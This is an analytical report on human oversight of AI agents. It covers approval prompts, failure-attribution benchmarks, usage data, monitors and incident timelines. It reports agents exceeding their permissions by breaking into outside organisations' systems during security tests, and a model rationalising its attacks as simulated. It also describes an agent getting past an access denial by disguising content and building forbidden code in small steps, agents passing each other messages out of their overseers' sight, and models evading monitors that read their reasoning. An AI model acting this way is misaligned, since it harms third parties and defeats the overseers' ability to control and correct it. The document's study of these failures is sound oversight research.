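The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of the 140 rules were set to "ask". Participants therefore still had to decide during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They had said beforehand that the assistant should never take 56 of the actions they were asked about, but they approved 24 of those 56. People in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

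In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If the model had blocked actions instead of referring them, no excess actions would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three of the eleven necessary ones. Some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but does little harm.

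Yan's participants had no money or data at stake. Some joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approving everything was statistically significant.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, although the two studies measured different things. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, faced at most 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers read commands, only one of which was dangerous. Even an expert can learn very little from a prompt that shows `python3 setup.py`, because the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the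 user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear.

Repeated approval of an agent's requests is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Agents can also actively mislead the person checking them. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that many were susceptible to this, and recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

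### Reserving people for plans and irreversible actions

One compromise is to let a classifier handle routine actions and ask people only about plans and irreversible steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts, so they seem to read the plans. However, they may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design.

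People who review an agent's plan may not judge it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. When they had to justify their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts might have rejected a harmful suggestion. But someone who approves an agent's plan may later give the agent's reasons as their own, which weakens the other main argument for human approval, that a responsible person can explain the decision.

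The case for human review is stronger for irreversible actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that the company's agent does not approve automatically, such as deleting critical folders, unless a user changes certain settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a prompt should restate the user's original goal and show what the action would lead to in combination with earlier ones. For example, an email with an attachment can look harmless if the prompt doesn't mention that the attachment is the customer list.

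At the retailer, a person who approves one refund a minute reaches the fiftieth within the first hour and handles 480 in a day. With five harmful refunds a day, staff who did as badly as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts would stop about one every four days. A classifier that caught 89 per cent of harmful refunds and wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of legitimate ones would stop four or five harmful refunds a day and block 40 legitimate ones. Both estimates indicate only the scale, because they use rates from coding commands and fraudulent refunds are probably harder to recognise.

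The retailer could instead block every refund to a different card, as its policy requires, and let people decide on the exceptions. With 100 honest customers and five thieves a day, three employees would each have 35 cases, one or two of them fraudulent. They would have time to phone the account holder on a number that was on file before the new card appeared, and could learn something that is not in the trace. However, the honest customers would have to wait for the call.

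## Experiments on tracing a failure to its cause

When a wrong refund gets past both the classifier and the staff, the retailer has to find the cause before it can prevent another. In experiments on failure attribution, a person or a model gets the trace of a failed run and tries to identify the component and step that caused the failure. A component may be a separate agent or a part of one, such as a planner or a checker.

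### What counts as the cause

Suppose the retailer has split its refund agent into five components. A customer wants to return an unwanted €80 blender 45 days after delivery. The policy allows 30 days for kitchen appliances and 60 days for furniture.

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Reads the request |
| 2 | Orders | Finds the order: blender, €80, delivered 45 days ago |
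| 3 | Policy | Looks up the furniture policy by mistake: 60 days |
| 4 | Policy | Reports that the return is in time |
| 5 | Coordinator | Asks whether the blender is unused |
| 6 | Coordinator | Records the customer's answer: yes |
| 7 | Coordinator | Decides to refund €80 |
| 8 | Checker | Confirms that the amount and card match the order |
| 9 | Payment | Refunds €80 |

The payment component only did what the coordinator told it to do, though someone tracing back from the loss would look there first. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and defines the cause as the earliest decisive error. A refusal at step 7 would have saved the €80, but so would the right lookup at step 3. Steps 1 and 2 contain no error, so the cause is step 3.

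Their formal definition also assumes that the components get every later step right. Taken literally, the definition would make a harmless slip at step 1 the cause, because correcting that slip would also correct the policy lookup. In practice, people applying it have to judge which errors mattered.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause differently, as the point where failure became inevitable. Under this definition, whether the checker is to blame depends on its job description, which may not be in the trace. If its job includes comparing each refund with the policy, the run could still have recovered until step 8, so the checker is to blame. If its job is only to compare amounts and cards, it made no mistake.

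### The right component but the wrong step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. The systems had tried to answer real-world questions, for instance by browsing the web and reading files. Software had assembled every system except Magentic-One, and the runs of these systems had at most ten steps. Magentic-One, a carefully designed system of five agents, had runs of up to 130 steps.

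Three experts labelled the faulty component and step in each run. This took them 84 hours, almost half an hour per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. At that pace, if the retailer found five harmful refunds a day, it could investigate them by hand in a little over two hours.

The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o as a judge and gave it the task in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The table averages the results for short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

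| Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The method that named the component most accurately did worse than guessing when naming the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge needs the whole log to compare components but has trouble finding one detail in a long text. In a combination of two methods, the judge first read the whole log to choose a component and then checked only that component's steps. It found the right step in 12.3 per cent of long runs, up from 7.9 per cent.

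The judge was more useful for counting failures by component across many runs than for diagnosing single runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the component that caused the most failures. The retailer could likewise use a weak judge to learn that its policy component needs attention, without trusting the judge's verdict on any particular refund.

### What improved the results by 2026

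Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked several of them to trace failures to their causes in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches for the error by following the dependencies between steps.

| Judge | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of the three single methods | 25.5% | 8.8% |
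| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The percentages for the two newest models imply that they were tested on only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so their results on long runs differ by a single run. The commercial models found the right step in 25 to 39 per cent of long runs, compared with at most 11 per cent for the small open models. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are not reliably better at this task is therefore true among the small models, but not when those are compared with the commercial ones. Naming the component is still easier than finding the step, and Claude Opus 5 named it correctly in 82 per cent of long runs.

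More complete logs also make failures easier to trace. Who&When records what each component produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete traces, including every component's inputs and instructions. Their judge found the right step in 17 per cent of runs when given only the outputs and in 30 per cent when given the full trace. In the blender run, a log of outputs would show that the policy component reported "in time", but not which policy text it had read.

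Some of the improvement came from simple changes. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded the judge of the instructions the human experts had followed, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on long runs from 6 to 24 per cent.

They also found that the labels in the Who&When benchmark were often doubtful. Of 29 long runs they reviewed, 14 had an uncertain label. In nine of these 14, the system had attempted the task several times, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore require reproducing some questionable human judgements. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a way to learn without them.

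Models may also contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48 per cent of short runs, compared with 14 per cent for the best prompt. The classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may partly have learned where errors tend to occur. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that unprocessed activations separate the faulty step from the others only to a limited extent, and they trained another model to bring out the difference. Operators can use these methods only if they have access to the model's internals.

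### Testing an explanation by replay

Ma and colleagues argue that a cause of failure inferred from a log is an untested hypothesis. The operator can test it by replay, restoring the run to a chosen point, changing something and letting the agent continue from there.

In the blender run, the retailer could restart at step 4 with the correct policy text. Suppose it does this 20 times and the agent refuses the refund 19 times. The retailer also needs a control, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. It restarts the run 20 times with the wrong text still in place, and the agent refuses once. The wrong text then explains almost all of the failure. Restarting before step 3 with nothing changed would show whether the policy component often picks the wrong policy or did so only this time. The replays need a copy of the payment system, or many of them would each cost another €80.

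DoVer automates the procedure. A language model divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, hypothesizes an error in each, and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The system runs each edited version three times. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction but make little or no progress.

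| Tasks | Attempts replayed | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One refuted hypothesis was that the failure occurred because the browsing agent had not opened a data file. The agent had already opened it, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. An engineer relying on this plausible diagnosis could easily have tried to fix the wrong component.

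Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the corrected instruction. For example, the browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases. Replay hadn't confirmed the suggested cause in these cases, but it helped the researchers find a missing tool.

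### Anthropic's revised explanation

Replay can also test the reasons an agent gives for its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In their reasoning text, the models often treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepted this explanation and blamed the test set-up more than the models.

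In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that confident account. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The most serious doubts concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

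Anthropic then replayed the run from two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one when it was about to commit to the upload. In some replays, the researchers edited the tool results to make the internet look more real, for instance by adding genuine certificate details, and in others they made it look more fake. In replays from the second point, the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent when it saw evidence of reality. But it continued to act outside the test environment in roughly 45 per cent of replays, whichever evidence it received.

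If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Stronger evidence did have this effect. When the tool results included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model may have needed to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop, or its talk of a simulation may have been a rationalisation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

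The same method gave more support to another model's explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

| Evidence added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
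| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, as its reasoning text suggested. But the model had hardly examined its assumption that it had permission. Whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded that nobody had.

Replay also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that newer models respond better. The sign had been an internal research model that stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When the researchers replayed up to ten further actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. A single trace may therefore not show what an agent usually does.

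These replays also have limitations. Another model invented the tool results in the longer replays, and language models classified most of the outcomes. The replays also began partway through a run, so a model may have just continued what it was already doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier.

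An agent's account of its reasons is therefore evidence to test, like any other diagnosis. In the headphone refund, the agent accepted the customer's story about a closed card in its reasoning text. The retailer could replay the run with the customer asking for the money on the new card without giving a reason. If the agent still pays, its decision did not depend on the story, and an instruction to distrust such stories would not fix the problem.

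A model's reasoning text can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning led it to classify the attack as harmless. Without the reasoning text, it flagged about 50 per cent. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. Operators should keep the reasoning text and have monitors assess the actions both with and without it.

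### Why a cause does not settle who is responsible

The counterfactual test often identifies several causes when it is applied beyond the trace. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off, and that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably also have helped. The company found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but concluded that it had been a mistake to omit certain training exercises, such as impossible tasks in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. These decisions involved an outside testing company, the people who wrote the prompts and the people who trained the model.

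Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It linked this approach to blameless reviews, in which engineers study a failure without looking for someone to punish. The company chose to take responsibility in this way, and a replay could not have determined whether it should.

The retailer faces a similar choice about the blender. Step 3 may have gone wrong because the model misread a clear title, because the search tool ranked the policies badly, or because an employee had named both documents "Returns". Replays could show that fixing any one of these would have prevented the payment. To decide who should be held responsible for the €80, the retailer must also know who agreed to maintain the documents, what the supplier promised about the search tool, and who approved the agent for use without a check against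 the policy. The law may divide responsibility differently.

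## What usage data and surveys show about oversight in practice

The testers and volunteers in the approval experiments supervised an agent that could not harm anything of theirs. Records of ordinary use show how people supervise agents when their own files and money are at risk. Most of these records belong to companies that sell agents, and the companies decide which figures to publish.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers' software accesses its models.

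### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

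Both figures can rise because interrupting partly replaces refusing. Suppose two users each want to correct the agent in 10 turns out of 100. One keeps the prompts on and makes six corrections by refusing a command and four by interrupting. The other turns the prompts off and has to interrupt all ten times. The second user interrupts more than twice as often but supervises the agent no more closely.

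Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Another 7 per cent came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The figures show that people are paying some attention, but they don't measure how often people would notice a harmful action.

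Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and they are unusually heavy users. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may mean that the agent needed less correction.

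Most turns are too short to need much supervision, with a median length of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and users are much less likely to watch the screen for that long.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent like the retailer's would probably not have stopped before the headphone refund, because the retailer's agent treated the thief's request as sensible in its reasoning text.

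### Why a model provider sees calls but not runs

An API customer's own software runs the agent and sends the model a series of separate requests, which Anthropic cannot reliably link to a single run. If the refund agent used Anthropic's API, Anthropic might see a request to pay €180 along with the conversation so far. It could not tell whether the payment went through, whether an employee checked it afterwards, or whether the same shopper had received another refund an hour earlier. The retailer has all of this information, so it cannot leave monitoring to its model provider.

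Anthropic had Claude classify each of the sampled calls. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent figure is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages handles text written by people, but none of them supervises it.

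The sample is also made up of calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times in a run has hundreds of chances to appear in it. Software engineering accounts for almost half the calls. Two of the refund agent's four calls, the payment and the email, are irreversible. That is 50 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the sample.

### Approvals and standing permissions

The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not by itself show that many people click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of that. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9 per cent, almost the same as someone who approves everything unread. The experiment in which most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command is much better evidence of inattention.

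The 97 per cent figure also excludes every action for which the user has switched off the prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain commands without a prompt. Such rules can be much broader than they look, since a rule that allows `python` allows any Python program.

Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow every command and another 43 per cent have rules that allow nearly every command. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users who let the agent run all or nearly all commands could be anywhere from 24 to 48 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off entirely.

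These figures date from before automatic review by the classifier became the default. An operator that studied its programmers' approvals in June would now have to study the classifier's decisions instead.

### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and automatic review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

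Harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. But Anthropic does not say how often its systems flag each kind of session, so such harm could still be more common across all sessions with automatic review.

| | Manual approval | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
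| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

The ranking reverses if the safety systems flag automatically reviewed sessions more than 2.6 times as often as the other kind (6.3 ÷ 2.4). This might happen because automatic review lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to trigger a flag over something minor. The systems might also flag both kinds at the same rate, in which case the advantage of automatic review would be real.

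The users may also have differed, since automatic review was still optional in May and June and the people who chose it may have had safer tasks or better backups. Anthropic found the same gap at every level of severity, but all the levels come from the same flagged sessions, so this does not resolve either problem.

A fairer test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and grade a random sample from each. This would take a lot of grading because, at the rate in the invented example, only about one in 1,600 manually approved sessions contains serious harm that the systems flag. A model could do most of the grading, though people would have to check its grades.

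### What a low alert count can prove

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's account of the first five months. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the reasoning text and tool results, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and people investigate them.

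The monitor covered tens of millions of runs and left less than 0.1 per cent of traffic unmonitored. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims.

If "tens of millions" of runs means at least 20 million, no more than one run in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. But the number of alerts also depends on the share of bad runs the monitor misses, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure this on real traffic. If the monitor catches only 1 per cent of bad runs, 1,000 true alerts would mean 100,000 bad runs.

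The absence of top-severity alerts has the same limitation. Suppose there were N runs with scheming, and the monitor had a chance c of catching each one independently. The chance that it caught none is:

(1 − c)^N

If c is 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no alerts falls below 5 per cent once N reaches 29, so the lack of alerts is good evidence that there were fewer than about 30 such runs. If c is 1 per cent, there could easily have been almost 300 without an alert, and if c is 0.1 per cent, almost 3,000. The tens of millions of harmless runs do not affect this calculation. A scheming model would try to avoid detection, so c may be much lower for scheming than for clumsier misbehaviour.

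OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. But employees report only what they notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. The tests in which staff deliberately staged attacks would be more informative if OpenAI published how many attacks they staged and how many the monitor caught. The monitor also had a perfect score on a separate test with sabotaged code, but OpenAI considers that test easier in several ways than real use.

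The result may not apply to newer models either, since OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning text, at least when told to.

The alerts were useful even though no reliable miss rate was available. In one case, an agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a forbidden piece of code in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before eventually complying. Tarre reports that OpenAI traced this behavior partly to its own instructions to the agent. Rewording those instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

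A 30-minute delay may be acceptable for unreleased code, but the refund agent would complete another 208 runs in that time. OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice the problem.

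### What operators say they do

Few operators publish usage data, so most of what is known about their oversight comes from surveys and interviews. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed responses from the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. They recruited survey participants mainly through social media and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, so careful or well-connected teams may be overrepresented. The research received gifts from companies that sell AI products, including Amazon, Google and IBM.

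Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A low number of steps can reflect a short task rather than close supervision. The refund agent makes only four tool calls before its run ends, so its operator might choose the lowest category even though nobody looks at the refund.

The survey also found that 74 per cent of teams rely on people to check whether the agent's output is correct. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 per cent. The figure includes checks by end users as well as by experts and operators, so a customer who reads an answer and accepts it might count.

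Some of the teams interviewed let the agent only read data and write reports, and engineers decide how to act on the reports. Others use a language model to score the agent's confidence, send doubtful cases to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal errors that the scoring model misses. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. One team whose AI agent handles insurance work learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

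Company surveys are less informative about oversight. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This could mean anything from a single trial to thousands of runs a day. McKinsey also earns money by advising companies on AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

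### Missing stop buttons and missing plans

Oversight also depends on what the product allows. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products in their index. Four products had no documented way, although they can act on their own. Some business platforms can only stop all of an operator's agents at once. The retailer starts about seven refund runs a minute, so on such a platform it would have to interrupt every customer's refund to stop one.

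Buyers can find out little about a product's safety in advance. The index has eight safety fields for each product, including risk evaluations and outside testing. Of the 240 fields across all products, 135 were empty. Business platforms had the highest share of empty fields, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information.

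*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops with around 200 participants. Workshop participants said that they lacked correct answers to compare outputs with and that logs were scattered across different systems. They were unsure how far performance could depart from a baseline before someone should act, who should do the monitoring, and what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

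The report has no estimate of how common these problems are. The workshops were held in spring 2025 with people already interested in monitoring, so the average operator may be less prepared. Human factors, such as how people use a system and respond to it, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from papers, while security made up a larger share of the excerpts. Researchers who study monitoring may therefore be giving too little attention to the problems operators face every day.

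### Where the accounts disagree

Surveys and usage data both show that most agents work for only a short time before a person has a chance to step in, but they differ on how much the person then does. Staufer and colleagues record that command-line agents require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as running commands. Claude Code did so by default, but the product data from June show that many users had switched the confirmations off or written rules that made them largely meaningless. An auditor who read only the documentation would therefore have overestimated the amount of review.

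The findings differ more on difficult tasks. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that errors become more common as tasks get more complex, and that they often have a person verify the output in response. In the API data, human involvement was less common for complex tasks, appearing in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may set more of the complex tasks.

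Both accounts could be accurate. A team might let its agent work alone for hours and then have an expert check the result, and a model provider would not see that check. Alternatively, the teams may have described their policy, while the API data recorded what happens when people are busy.

The retailer could find out which is true of its own staff by recording when an employee opens the trace of a refund the agent has referred, how long the trace stays open and what the employee decides. If a trace takes a minute to read and most approvals come after five seconds, employees are approving most of these refunds without reading the whole trace, despite the retailer's claim that a person reviews them. The retailer could also add a few made-up refunds that break the policy and count how many its staff catch.

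## Incidents and how long they took to detect

Incident reports reveal more about how operators react to harmful runs than ordinary usage data, which contain few such runs. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the most detailed reports in 2026, after agents taking security tests broke into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests. The dates in these reports show when somebody could first have noticed, when an alarm went off, and how long it took before a person with the power to stop the agents understood what they were doing.

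### Eight weeks at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The agents should have had no internet access, but they got it through a shared server that supplied them with software packages. They went to Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there. OpenAI gives the dates in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

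| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves a file on the shared server for the first time | No one on record |
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving each other messages there | No one on record |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | At about this time, an internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm about activity inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
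| 5 July | Another alarm follows after the server fails under the agents' traffic | Responders find that someone has taken control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume with a rebuilt server | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No one on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A third alarm goes off, about activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |
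| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live server workers and copied four private code repositories. None of OpenAI's alarms were about this break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

The alarm on 19 July was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server, so it would probably have eventually linked the intrusion to OpenAI on its own.

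### Seen but not stopped

The detection delay depends on which event counts as the start of the harm. OpenAI recognized the 11 July break-in on 20 July, nine days later. But agents had been accessing the internet against the rules since 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI recognized the break-in, and a team had seen some of this access at about the time it began.

Better monitors would have solved only part of the problem. Nobody seems to have noticed the agents' messages for the first two weeks, or their activity between 8 and 13 July. But the other failures happened after someone had noticed. OpenAI mentions no response to the May sighting, and it concedes that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

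The alarm went off on 27 June, the day after agents had gained administrator rights on the server. Staff correctly worked out that agents in ExploitGym were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised letting the run continue. The agents kept control of the server for another week. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but staff may have seen the hacking as part of the task, since ExploitGym is a hacking test. A refund agent's payments to thieves can also look like its normal work.

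On 5 July the responders treated the server as the problem, so they rebuilt it, blocked the flaws that the agents had used and reported the vulnerability to the manufacturer. They did not change the agents, which found another way onto the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at that point of the agents' message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier.

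Another warning sign, which needed no security tool to detect, was that most of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were ones no model has ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 such tasks out of 898, and some may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This may be partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks, and those that worked longer were also more likely to join the message board.

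The retailer's agent cannot complete its task when the payment system is down and a customer insists on a refund, so the retailer could look at those runs first. If the refund tool fails and the agent then tries a tool it rarely uses for refunds, such as one that issues vouchers, a person should check what it is doing.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of reasoning text and actions, which had concentrated on coding agents, to agents in training and testing. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers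 the page.

On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they could not have called the alarm false because they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, so if the June alarm had fallen into a lower class, staff could still have let the run continue. When OpenAI published its report, it was still working out which behaviours belong in which class and who may decide to pause or restart a run.

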